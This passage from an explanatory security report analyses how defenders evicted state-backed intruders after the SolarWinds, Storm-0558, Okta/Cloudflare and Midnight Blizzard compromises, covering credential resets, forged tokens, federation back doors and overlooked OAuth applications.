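Both reasons for the wait are about keeping the network running, but the forged ticket also keeps working during that time. Shaikh and Garg, two Microsoft engineers who answered customers' questions about the procedure on a company blog, wrote that a gap of 10 hours or more can greatly reduce disruption and "makes the auditors happy", but may bring no security benefit. CISA's order removes most of the conflict, since an intruder outside a disconnected network cannot use a forged ticket there during the wait.

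The resets can still cause trouble. Shaikh and Garg warned that programs relying on the directory lose their tickets and all reauthenticate with the domain controllers at once. Some non-Windows machines could not get new tickets until their old ones expired. A domain controller that was not exchanging updates during the reset may lose the trust of the others. Administrators can't restore a single domain controller from an old backup afterwards because its krbtgt password no longer matches, so they have to set up a new domain controller. CISA added that networks where nobody has ever changed the password may have problems because it uses outdated encryption.

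Administrators following a checklist entry for "krbtgt" can also miss keys. Read-only domain controllers, which organisations sometimes place in less secure offices, have their own krbtgt accounts. Organisations that use Microsoft's cloud Kerberos service have another account, krbtgt_AzureAD, and administrators must replace its key with a different tool.

Shaikh and Garg also disagree in part with CISA's sequence. They wrote that organisations typically reset krbtgt during a recovery after making sure all back doors are closed, whereas CISA put the resets before the removal of known malware. Malware on a domain controller could copy the new key, but it could not send the key out while the network was offline. CISA's sequence therefore works only if the agency finds that malware before reconnecting the network. Shaikh and Garg called it "game over" when an intruder has reached the domain controllers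 and holds the krbtgt key, because by then the intruder may have built other ways to get the next key.

Microsoft's emergency procedure for replacing federation certificates has no waiting period. In a routine replacement, the other organisations and services that accept the company's sign-ins have time to pick up the new certificate before the old one is removed. In an emergency, sign-ins may fail until every partner has the new certificates. Some partners can't fetch them automatically, so an administrator has to send them the public part and ask them to install it. Microsoft understandably doesn't estimate how long this takes, since it depends on other organisations' staff.

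Administrators also have to delete the old certificate from the federation server and replace the separate certificates that secure its web connections. Then they revoke refresh tokens, which signs staff out of their phones and webmail. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) advises against using backup certificates stored on the federation servers. It also tells administrators to confirm that the compromised certificate is not among those the cloud tenant now trusts. This check takes little effort and would reveal if an administrator had replaced the certificate only once.

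### Acting early or watching longer

Responders who have found part of an intruder's access can remove it immediately or leave it in place while they quietly look for the rest. CISA tried both approaches within a month. *ED 21-01*, its emergency directive of 13 December 2020, gave agencies until noon the next day to confirm that they had disconnected or switched off affected Orion machines. Agencies with the necessary staff and tools first had to copy each machine's memory, which is lost when the power goes off. Agencies without them disconnected the machines immediately, at the risk of losing that evidence. The directive also required agencies to remove every account the intruder controlled and every form of persistence they had identified.

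On 6 January 2021 CISA told the agencies with signs of further intruder activity to keep the affected machines disconnected and to consult CISA before rebuilding or reinstalling them. Wiping a machine destroys its evidence of which accounts the intruder used and where the intruder went next.

One reason to evict an intruder early is to limit the damage. Until the eviction, the intruder can read mail, copy files and create more access, so the access that responders are trying to find may be growing. Waiting is most useful when the intruder does not know about the investigation, but the SolarWinds intruders knew by 13 December, when FireEye and the US government had both made the campaign public. An agency that kept no logs from spring 2020 would also know no more about that period after watching for another month.

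Responders who favour waiting worry that a partial eviction would reveal which routes the defenders know about and leave the others open. The agency may then have to disconnect for several days again, against an intruder who is now more careful. In December 2020, CISA (2020) warned that these intruders had the resources, patience and expertise "to resist eviction". In March 2021, CISA told leaders that the intruders had created back doors so that they could return.

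In principle, investigating longer before an eviction is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of a failed eviction by more than the harm the intruder does in the meantime. Suppose a failure would cost an agency $10 million, and another week of searching would lower its probability from 40 to 25 percent. That week would reduce the expected cost by $1.5 million, so the agency should wait only if it expects the intruder to do less harm than that. In practice, responders rarely know any of these figures. The harm is especially hard to put a dollar figure on when the intruder is a foreign intelligence service reading government mail.

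CISA solved this by separating containment from eviction. It had Orion disconnected within a day, but the eviction guidance appeared 152 days after the directive, and the main deadline was 63 days after that. It is hard to tell how much of this time was deliberate investigation and how much was planning. Assuming the worst about unexplained credentials also made the choice easier, because an agency that rebuilds everything does not need to know exactly what the intruder touched. The agency still needs to know how far the rebuild must extend, so the guidance begins with trust boundaries.

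### What agencies reported

The fullest public account of the results is *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By August 2021, four agencies had reported completing the pre-eviction phase and had either completed the eviction on the relevant networks or planned to, in both cases "with deviations" from CISA's guidance. Four more had completed only the pre-eviction phase and reported that they did not have to go further.

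GAO counted finished and planned evictions together, so its figures do not show how many agencies met the July deadline. CISA had said every step was necessary to remove the intruder fully, but the deviations are hard to interpret because one could be anything from a skipped password reset to a sensible adjustment for an unusual network. A CISA official told GAO that CISA was reviewing the responses and contacting agencies where necessary.

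GAO also collected what 23 large civilian agencies told CISA about the intrusion. Five had seen anomalous activity, 14 had not, and the other four had no relevant networks or gave no answer. Eleven had enough data to understand what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. Six did not, one could not say, and five gave no answer or considered the question not applicable.

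The six cast doubt on the count of 14, because an agency without records may see nothing unusual even if an intruder was there. GAO's totals do not show how many agencies are in both groups. Of the 12 agencies that shared lessons from SolarWinds and a separate attack on Microsoft's mail servers, eight said gaps in their logs and network monitoring had kept them from responding quickly. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none.

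GAO did not independently check whether the evictions had worked. Jennifer Franks, one of the directors responsible for the review, told Federal News Network that GAO had not examined the forensics or remediation in depth and had concentrated on how the government coordinated its response. The National Security Council conducted a 60-day review of the incident but restricted access to its contents. In May 2021 President Biden ordered that a Cyber Safety Review Board be created to review the SolarWinds compromise first, but the board did not yet exist in December.

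There is also little public information about cost. According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, spent $93 million on the effects of the breach in the 2022 financial year alone. That sum covers mitigation, recovery and the reduction of other vulnerabilities, and does not show what an eviction cost any one agency. The three to five days offline were CISA's planning estimate, not a measured duration.

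A 2023 audit by DHS OIG, the department's inspector general, found that CISA had lacked backup communication systems, staff and secure space during the response. Backup communications matter to an agency that tells others to keep their plans off compromised networks. FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023) reported that when the breach came to light, CISA also lacked some of the data it needed from agencies for its federal monitoring programme. The inspector general said CISA's view of agency networks still needed "significant improvements". CISA was therefore poorly placed to independently check agencies' assessments of their remaining risk.

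### Back doors on the federation server

The same group continued to attack federation servers after SolarWinds. In September 2021 Microsoft, which then called the group Nobelium, described FoggyWeb, a back door the group had been installing on these servers since at least April. It could copy a server's configuration and decrypted signing certificate, and download and run other malicious programs.

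Even if responders correctly replace the certificates twice, the intruder can copy the new ones while the back door is running. Responders have to remove the back door or rebuild the server before replacing the certificates.

MagicWeb, which Microsoft described in August 2022, let intruders sign in as any user without stealing the signing key. The intruders had obtained administrator rights on a customer's federation server and replaced one of its genuine components with an altered version. This changed what the server accepted as proof of identity and what it wrote in its tokens. The server signed those tokens with whatever key was current, so replacing the key would not have stopped them. Microsoft thought the intruders had possibly used MagicWeb to keep their access while the victim was trying to remove them.

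Neither discovery shows that an eviction after SolarWinds failed. The group could have broken into these servers separately, and the first known use of FoggyWeb came before CISA published its guidance. Both back doors still support CISA's insistence on rebuilding altered machines as well as replacing secrets, and Microsoft's advice to move sign-in off the customer's own servers altogether.

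## Stolen keys and overlooked credentials, 2023

A company that moves sign-in to Microsoft's cloud no longer keeps a signing key on its own servers, but it then depends on Microsoft to protect Microsoft's keys. In May and June 2023 an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, linked to the Chinese government, read business mail using tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key. That November an intruder got into Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with four credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace after a breach at Okta, its identity provider.

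The fullest account of the Microsoft case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it read the mail of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service, but Microsoft believes it chose few targets partly to avoid detection.

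### A key kept past its retirement date

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, although Microsoft had automated the process for business accounts. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for the age of the remaining keys.

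Retiring a signing key means that the identity provider stops signing with it and the services that receive tokens stop trusting it. By 2023 Microsoft no longer signed tokens with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it. The key's certificate had expired in 2021, according to the cloud security company Wiz. Feisty Duck, a publisher, noted in its newsletter that it was unclear why the key still worked two years later.

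A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for business mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one list for applications that serve both kinds of customer. These applications had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the key was the right kind for the account, but Microsoft's programming libraries checked only the signature. When the mail system switched to the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed that the libraries made both checks, so the system began to accept consumer keys for business mailboxes.

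This flaw therefore entered the mail system about a year after Microsoft had planned to retire the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the group could not have used it to read business mail, even with the flaw.

### Eleven days from report to remedy

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a licence that included a log of each time someone opened a mail item, and many SolarWinds victims had lacked this log. Its security staff had used the log to write a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that alerted them when an unusual application opened a mailbox. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it picked up in mid-June could have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

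The Commerce Department did not have the licence. Microsoft switched the log on after the intrusion but could not supply entries for earlier activity, because it had never collected them. Microsoft initially gave Commerce 21 June as the date the group had accessed its data, but other audit logs later showed access on 6 June.

For the first ten days, Microsoft wrongly assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many devices as it could from British victims. Cleaning the devices would have stopped token theft, but the group was forging tokens with a key it held. Between 21 and 24 June, after State had confirmed the intrusion, the group got into six more of the department's accounts.

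Microsoft's analysts eventually found that the credentials used at the mail service did not match any tokens in the identity provider's logs. Mandiant had judged a similar comparison impractical for most SolarWinds victims, who would have had to match their own server's records against the cloud's. But Microsoft ran both the identity provider and the mail service. On 26 June it discovered that the group's tokens had been signed with the 2016 key.

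### Ending the forgery

Once Microsoft knew which stolen key the group was using, it could stop the forgery for every customer at once. Microsoft published the matching public key, which services used to check the tokens' signatures. Once a service stopped trusting that public key, it rejected every forged token, old or new, even those used against victims nobody had identified. Customers did not have to do anything, whereas each victim of Golden SAML had to replace its own key.

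Microsoft carried out the work in four steps.

| Date in 2023 | What Microsoft did | What the group lost |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Stopped a mail function from renewing tokens it had issued itself | The ability to extend access it had already obtained |
| 27 June | Made Outlook's web service reject tokens signed with the stolen key | Access to business mail |
| 29 June | Finished replacing the consumer signing keys | The ability to forge tokens with the stolen key |
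| 3 July | Blocked the key for all affected consumer customers | The use of tokens issued earlier |

The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the key's invalidation to 24 June in one passage, but elsewhere says Microsoft did not discover the key's role until 26 June. Microsoft's own sequence is more plausible.

The renewal function shows why blocking a key may not be enough. The group could present a forged token, receive an access token from the mail service itself, and then exchange that token for another. As in the System R database, access that began with one invalid credential had passed to credentials that looked valid on their own. Microsoft also cleared stored data in other systems so that everything derived from the stolen key would stop working.

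The group's behaviour afterwards suggests that the measures worked. It tried and failed to make new tokens, and it turned to phishing to get back into mailboxes it had already read. It would have had little reason to do this if it still had access.

The choice of key also made the victims easier to find. No Microsoft system signed business tokens with a consumer key, so every request that used a business token signed this way came from the group. At a SolarWinds victim, genuine and forged tokens could carry the same key's signature. Microsoft believes it has identified exactly whom the group targeted. Its start date of 15 May is less certain. The board heard that this date was based on logs kept for only 30 days and that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

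Replacing the key offered only limited protection outside Microsoft's own services. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* argued that the incident was broader than people first assumed. SC Media reported Wiz's warning that applications that stored their own copies of Microsoft's public keys might continue to trust the stolen key. Wiz also pointed out that the group could have used its time inside victims' systems to set up other means of access that did not depend on the key. Microsoft agreed that the key could have given access to other applications but, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, was confident that the group had used it only for mail.

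### How the group got the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer. Nine months later, teams were still trying to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for the theft. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, leaving a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. According to Microsoft's explanation, the dump contained the key, and staff moved it to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 then took over the account of an engineer who had access to the dump. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

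Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the board so in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It kept a version of the crash-dump theory as its leading hypothesis. The group had compromised an engineer's account in 2021 and shown interest in identity systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this to the key.

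Not knowing how the key was stolen also makes eradication harder, because the thief may be able to take its replacement the same way. Microsoft responded by replacing all the consumer keys that were valid at the time and moving the new ones to the more isolated store it used for business keys. It also argued that Storm-0558's turn to other techniques indicated that the group could no longer use any signing key. That is reasonable evidence that the group can no longer use the stolen key, but weaker evidence that it has no other key in reserve. If the 2021 theory is right, the group held the 2016 key for about two years before anyone caught it using one. The board considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

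The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. It also recommended recording every token when it is issued and rejecting any token that is not in the record, as Google tries to do where possible. A forger with a stolen key would then also have to alter the record. The board acknowledged that this can't protect outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's sign-in.

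### From Okta's support desk to Cloudflare

Okta's customers sometimes send its support staff a recording of their browser's traffic to help them reproduce a fault. A recording may include a session token, which the browser presents to show that its user has already signed in. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023) reported that an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The intruder used tokens from the files to take over sessions at five of them.

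Customers again reported the suspicious activity, the password manager company 1Password on 29 September and the security company BeyondTrust on 2 October. At BeyondTrust, the intruder had used a token within 30 minutes of an administrator uploading the file. The intruder then created an account named like BeyondTrust's existing service accounts, which are for programs instead of people.

On 17 October Okta disabled the account the intruder had used in its support system and revoked the session tokens in the files it knew the intruder had opened. It then discovered that its logs for the final hours were incomplete. On 19 October it found more stolen files and revoked the tokens in those too. Cloudflare had detected an intruder using one of its session tokens on 18 October. That token may have been in one of the files Okta found on 19 October, although Bradbury does not say when Okta found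 the file containing it.

Cloudflare published an account of its response within days, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023). The intruder had taken over two employees' accounts in Cloudflare's Okta system, but the company wrote that it had contained the incident before the intruder could "establish persistence". It found no effect on customers' data or systems.

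The intruder had also obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, as the company explained months later. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, list the four it missed:

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Service token for Moveworks, an outside application | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its wiki and bug database |
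| Service account for Smartsheet, another outside application | Administrator rights over the bug database |
| Service account for Bitbucket | The source code management system |
| Service account in Amazon's cloud | A separate environment for Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no customer data |

Cloudflare did not rotate these credentials because staff mistakenly believed that nobody used them. That was a poor reason to leave them alone, since revoking an unused credential disrupts nothing, while one wrongly thought to be unused still gives an intruder with a copy access to a working system. At worst, revoking them would have broken a connection to a program such as Smartsheet, which would have revealed the mistake. The oversight is understandable, though, because a rotation requires giving the new secret to somebody, and when a credential has no known user, there is nobody to give it to.

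Cloudflare missed four credentials out of several thousand, which is about the error rate assumed in the earlier calculation for a complete search. It faced the unfavourable case in that calculation, because the intruder had copies of all the credentials and could try each one.

### November at Cloudflare

The intruder began testing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November, 27 days after the October attack. The intruder could not get into Cloudflare's Okta system or customer dashboard, but the credential for the separate Amazon environment worked. On 15 November the intruder reached the Atlassian system with the Moveworks token and signed in with the Smartsheet account.

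The next day the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a user who looked like an ordinary Cloudflare employee, and added that user to several groups. Prince and colleagues describe this as a fallback in case Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. After pausing for several days, the intruder used the same administrator rights on 22 November to install remote-control software on the Atlassian server. In the delegation graph, the overlooked Smartsheet account now had arrows to another account and to a program on a server, both of which would keep working if the Smartsheet account were removed.

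At 15:58 on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. This triggered an automatic alert, and Cloudflare discovered the intruder two minutes after the change.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | Security staff receive the alert | 0 minutes |
| 16:12 | They start to investigate | 12 minutes |
| 16:35 | They deactivate the Smartsheet account | 35 minutes |
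| 17:23 | They find and deactivate the intruder's fallback account | 83 minutes |
| 21:31 | They block the intruder's known network addresses | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder | 18 hours 44 minutes |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control software | 19 hours 59 minutes |

The staff reacted quickly for a public holiday, and they were right to remove the Smartsheet account before the fallback account it had created. But the fallback account remained for another 48 minutes, and the software for more than 18 hours after that. Blocking the known addresses did not end the activity either, since the last sign of the intruder came 13 hours later.

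The intruder looked for information about Cloudflare's defences. They opened 36 of the more than two million entries in the bug database, including some about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Someone who reads such entries can learn which credentials the defenders have already replaced. The intruder also opened 202 wiki pages and viewed 120 of 11,904 source code repositories, then packed 76 of those repositories into archives on the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not establish whether the archives had left the server, so it treated them as stolen and replaced the secrets it found in the code, including encrypted ones.

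### The second clean-up

From 27 November Cloudflare put much of its technical staff on a project called "Code Red", whose immediate phase lasted until 5 January 2024. Staff rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, so this time nobody had to judge which ones were in use. They ran forensic checks on 4,893 systems, then wiped, reinstalled and restarted every machine in the company's global network. They also searched bug reports and source code for forgotten secrets and deleted the browser recordings that employees had uploaded to the wiki.

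The intruder had tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in service. Cloudflare returned the data centre's equipment to its manufacturers, and although their specialists found no sign of tampering, Cloudflare replaced it.

Cloudflare made the 5,000 rotations after the November intrusion, as Cybersecurity Dive correctly reports. It replaced every production credential only after the partial rotation had failed. Some secondary accounts wrongly describe the rotations as its response to the Okta breach in October, which makes it look as if Cloudflare was breached despite having already replaced everything.

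Cloudflare has not said what the project cost, but says it was the company's highest priority for over a month. Revoking four more credentials in October would have taken very little work by comparison. But much of the later work would have been hard to justify in October, when Cloudflare had no sign that anyone had got into its Atlassian server.

### When a search finds nothing

On 26 November Cloudflare brought in the security company CrowdStrike to investigate independently and to search for any access the intruder still had. Prince and colleagues report that CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed and confirmed that the last evidence of the intruder was from 10:44 on 24 November. They concluded that Cloudflare fully understood what the intruder had done.

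How much a search like this proves depends on how likely it was to detect any remaining access. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an intruder still has access, and that a search would detect it nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent. If the search would detect it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 15 percent. If the access leaves no trace in the records, the chance stays at 20 percent, however skilled the investigators are.

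Okta's investigation initially failed in this last way. For 14 days, its staff looked for stolen files in the log entries created when someone opens a file from a support case, but the intruder had gone straight to the list of files, which creates a different kind of entry. Bradbury reports that the staff found the downloads only after BeyondTrust gave them one of the intruder's network addresses.

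Okta later found another error in its analysis. Its staff had recreated a report that the intruder had downloaded, but they had applied filters that the intruder had not used. When they checked again, they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains that the larger file listed the names and email addresses of all users of its customer support system.

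Cloudflare's October statement that the intruder had not established persistence had a similar weakness. A copied credential leaves no trace in the systems it opens until someone uses it. For 27 days the intruder held working credentials for Cloudflare's Atlassian server, and Cloudflare could have searched that server thoroughly and found nothing.

CrowdStrike's finding is stronger evidence than that statement. By then the intruder had been active for ten days, so investigators had known accounts, addresses and software to search for. CrowdStrike also brought in different people, which reduces the risk that everyone overlooked the same thing. But both investigations relied on what Cloudflare's systems had recorded, and those records were not enough to determine whether the 76 archives had left the server. CrowdStrike's confirmation therefore makes a hidden foothold less likely but does not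 rule one out.

Cloudflare's mass rotation gives better grounds for confidence because it did not depend on detecting the intruder. Replacing a credential made any stolen copy useless, even if no log recorded the theft, but staff could only replace credentials they knew existed.

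## Malicious applications in Microsoft's own tenant, 2024

In late November 2023, a Russian intelligence group guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. The group, which Microsoft now calls Midnight Blizzard, was also behind the SolarWinds intrusions. From the test account it got into Microsoft's corporate tenant and used applications of its own to copy mail from senior executives and from cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024 and cut off the group's access to the mailboxes within about a day, but by March the group had got into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems.

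Microsoft attributed the group's return to secrets in the stolen mail, such as passwords and keys that people had put in their messages. A common explanation is instead that Microsoft could not find every malicious application. The two explanations call for different work, because searching a tenant can find a leftover application but not a password in an intruder's copy of an email.

### From a test account to executives' mail

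Microsoft published its most detailed description of the intrusion on 25 January 2024. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, few enough times to avoid locking them. It sent its traffic through home internet connections, so its IP addresses changed constantly and were shared with ordinary people. The account it got into belonged to an old test tenant and did not require a second factor.

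The group then found and took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate tenant. It created more applications and a user account to consent to them in that tenant. It then used the old application to give the new ones the Exchange role full_access_as_app, which lets an application open mailboxes. The new applications signed in to Exchange Online under their own identities and collected employees' mail.

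Microsoft did not explain how the group took over the old application, what the elevated access consisted of, or how many new applications the group registered and where. In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) of the security company SpecterOps tried to work out the missing steps from what Entra ID allows.

Robbins took Microsoft's word "compromise" to mean that the group had added its own secret or certificate to the application's registration in the test tenant. The SolarWinds intruders had done the same to their victims' applications. Such a credential also works for the application's service principals in other tenants, so an intruder in a poorly protected test tenant could use it to get into the corporate one.

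The new user account probably did less than Microsoft's description suggests, because an ordinary user can't give an application more access than the user has. On Robbins's reading, the consent created a service principal for each new application in the corporate tenant. These service principals gained access to other people's mail afterwards, when the intruders used the old application to give them the Exchange role.

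Robbins's most serious inference, based on that last step, was that the group had full control of Microsoft's corporate tenant. He said a service principal can assign such a role only if it holds one of three top administrator roles, the AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission, or another permission that lets it make itself an administrator. Any of these would have given the group full control, and he thought AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All was the most likely.

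The conclusion about full control is better supported than the choice of permission, since every possibility on Robbins's list leads to full control. Microsoft described only "elevated access" and reported that the group had opened only a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes. Both accounts can be true, because the group was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about it. That would not require opening many mailboxes, and doing more would have made the group easier to notice.

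### Removing one piece at a time

Most of the delegation graph can be drawn from Microsoft's statements. One arrow is based on Robbins's belief that the old application's privileges had also let the group create the new user.

| Point in the graph | What its holder could create or obtain |
|---|---|
| Test account | Control of the old test application |
| Old test application | The new user account, and the mailbox role for the new applications |
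| New user account | Service principals for the new applications, by consenting to them |
| New applications with the mailbox role | Employees' mail |
| Stolen mail | Passwords, certificates and keys |
| Secrets from the mail | Some source code repositories and internal systems |

Most single removals would have left the group able to read mail, or able to regain that ability quickly.

| What responders remove | What the group keeps |
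|---|---|
| Only the test account | The old application, through any secret the group had added to it, and the new applications |
| Only the new user account | The old application, and the new applications with their mailbox role |
| Only the old application | The new applications with their mailbox role |
| Only one of the new applications | Any others, and the old application |
| All the new applications | The old application, which could give the mailbox role to replacements |
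| Every account and application above | The copied mail and the secrets in it |

Microsoft wrote that intruders who misuse OAuth applications can keep their access after losing the account they started with, which confirms the general point behind the first row. Deleting the new user would also have achieved little, because by then the applications held the mailbox role directly.

The old application was the most important one to disable first, since it could authorise replacements for the others. But if Robbins is right about its privileges, it could also have created an administrator or given another application the same power, and either could have restored the old application after it was disabled. Responders would then have had to block every account and application they knew the group controlled at the same time, and check every other highly privileged account and application in the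 corporate tenant, whether or not the logs connected it with the group. Microsoft did not describe the order in which it worked.

### Access with no user signed in

The Exchange role was so useful to the group because, like the mail archiver's permission, it is application-only. A delegated permission from the new user would have let the applications open only that user's mailbox, which was presumably empty.

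For the same reason, resetting the executives' passwords would not have stopped the applications. To end application-only access, an administrator has to remove the role from the service principal, or disable or delete the service principal.

In its guidance after the attack, Microsoft advised customers to list the privileges of all their users, service principals and other identities. It told them to look most closely at identities that nobody recognises, that are no longer in use or that have more access than they need, and to pay particular attention to application-only permissions. It also advised removing two permissions for reading mail through Exchange Web Services, a programming interface, from any application that no longer needs them. One is full_access_as_app, and the other lets an application act for a signed-in user.

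A review of those two permissions would miss ApplicationImpersonation, the Exchange impersonation role that Mandiant had added to its list in October 2021. Exchange keeps its own record of who holds the role, so administrators have to check there as well. Some holders are legitimate, such as video conferencing or customer management systems that work with mailboxes on users' behalf. Microsoft recommended a newer form of permission for applications that need mail, which covers only specified mailboxes.

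Robbins advised administrators to start with privileged applications from other tenants, which he called foreign applications. In early 2024 these were tedious to find, because the web portal listed the service principals that held powerful permissions but did not name the permission or show which tenant an application came from. Administrators had to look in the underlying data. Some of these applications would be legitimate, because companies such as Okta and Quest sell products that need these privileges, so someone who knew the organisation had to decide which ones were.

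Administrators can remove a foreign application's privileges in their own tenant, which makes every copy of its secret useless there. They can't rely on replacing the secret, because it may be on a registration in a tenant they don't control. Robbins recommended removing privileges immediately from any application that turned out not to be legitimate.

Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports applications from other tenants in the vast majority of the tenants the company reviews, though its clients may not be typical. These applications often have extensive application permissions, but most don't hold privileged administrator roles. They are usually products that someone bought, but their security still depends on how well the other organisation protects the registration.

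### Seven weeks undetected, one day to remove

Microsoft detected the intrusion about seven weeks after it began. Its investigators examined Exchange Web Services activity and audit logs, and drew on what they already knew about the group. They could not rely on searching for the group's network addresses because the group changed them too often.

The applications' behaviour was easier to recognise. Microsoft listed alerts that can reveal this kind of attack, including one for an application with application-only permissions that starts reading large numbers of messages. Another detects a sharp rise in an application's mail requests within a few days of someone adding a new secret or certificate to it. An application that has the mailbox role but isn't reading mail would not set off either alert.

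Microsoft reported in its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US securities regulator, that it removed the group's access to the email accounts "on or about January 13, 2024". This statement covers only the email accounts, and Microsoft was still investigating the extent of the incident. In its first public announcement, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

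### Secrets in the stolen mail

Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group was using information from the stolen mail to get, or try to get, into other systems. The group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The company had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

The January statement may still have been correct. Microsoft had seen the new activity "in recent weeks" and did not say when the group first accessed source code, so that access may have begun after 19 January. If so, the January investigation could have correctly established what the group had done by then without identifying what it could still do.

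The stolen mail extended the group's access, as the database password did in the archiver example. Removing the group's applications could not take back messages it had already copied. Microsoft had to identify the stolen messages and attached documents, find the secrets in them, work out what each secret gave access to and have it replaced.

Some secrets were in emails between Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft could replace its own credentials, but it had to ask customers to replace those that opened their systems. It was contacting these customers "as we discover them in our exfiltrated email", which suggests that it was still searching in March. The group could search the same emails, and it needed to find only one secret that still worked.

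The group's access to source code could have lengthened the search again, since code can contain secrets too, as Cloudflare's did. Microsoft did not announce whether the group had found any in its repositories. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reports that a company spokesman would not describe the source code or say what it might let the group do.

The group was also looking for new accounts to compromise. Microsoft reported that some parts of the attack, such as password guessing across many accounts, grew by as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. That figure is a maximum and counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft was therefore still facing attempts to break in while it cleaned up after the first intrusion.

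Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A* (2024), an amendment to the January notice, states that the group "continues to use" information it obtained and that further unauthorised access may occur.

### Emergency Directive 24-02

Federal agencies were among the customers whose correspondence the group had stolen. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024) required these agencies to look for exposed credentials and replace any they found. CISA sent the directive to agencies on 2 April 2024, 25 days after Microsoft's March announcement, and made it public on 11 April.

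By then Microsoft and CISA had notified every federal agency whose correspondence they had identified as stolen. Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata for stolen emails that contained secrets. Metadata identifies a message without reproducing its contents. Microsoft also agreed to provide metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if a joint federal investigative task force requested it.

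Agencies had to act immediately on any token, password or key that they knew or suspected the group had obtained. They had until 30 April to reset credentials in the associated applications and deactivate any they no longer used. They also had to review sign-ins, issued tokens and other activity for the accounts concerned. This review matters because an intruder could have used a secret to create more access before the agency replaced it.

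CISA also required every affected agency to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and assess the risk, even if Microsoft had found no secrets in it. The deadline was again 30 April. The review partly repeated Microsoft's work, but it was useful because agency staff were more likely to recognise an unlabelled password or a description of a system that would help an intruder.

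Agencies had to report their status by 8 April and again by 1 May, then weekly until they had dealt with every exposed credential. CISA was to report on progress and unresolved problems to the secretary of homeland security and the White House budget office by 1 September. The directive does not include the number of affected agencies or exposed secrets, so outsiders can't use it to judge the size of the task.

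The requirements covered only federal civilian agencies, although CISA warned that other organisations might have had correspondence stolen. Those organisations relied on Microsoft to tell them. In January, Microsoft had begun notifying its employees whose mail the group had opened and, separately, other organisations that the group was targeting. By March, it was contacting customers whose secrets it had found in the stolen mail.

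CISA announced on 8 January 2026 that it had closed the directive, according to Arghire's *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over* (2026). HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) gives CISA's reasons: the objectives had been achieved, the requirements no longer matched the current risk, and changes in practice had made the directive obsolete. CISA closed its SolarWinds directive of December 2020 on the same day and for the same reasons.

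Under its terms, ED 24-02 could end when CISA determined that agencies had completed every required action, or when CISA terminated it in some other way. The announcement does not specify which happened. The directive concerned agencies' credentials and correspondence, so its closure is some evidence that agencies dealt with those, but it is not a finding about the applications in Microsoft's tenant.

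### Whether an application survived

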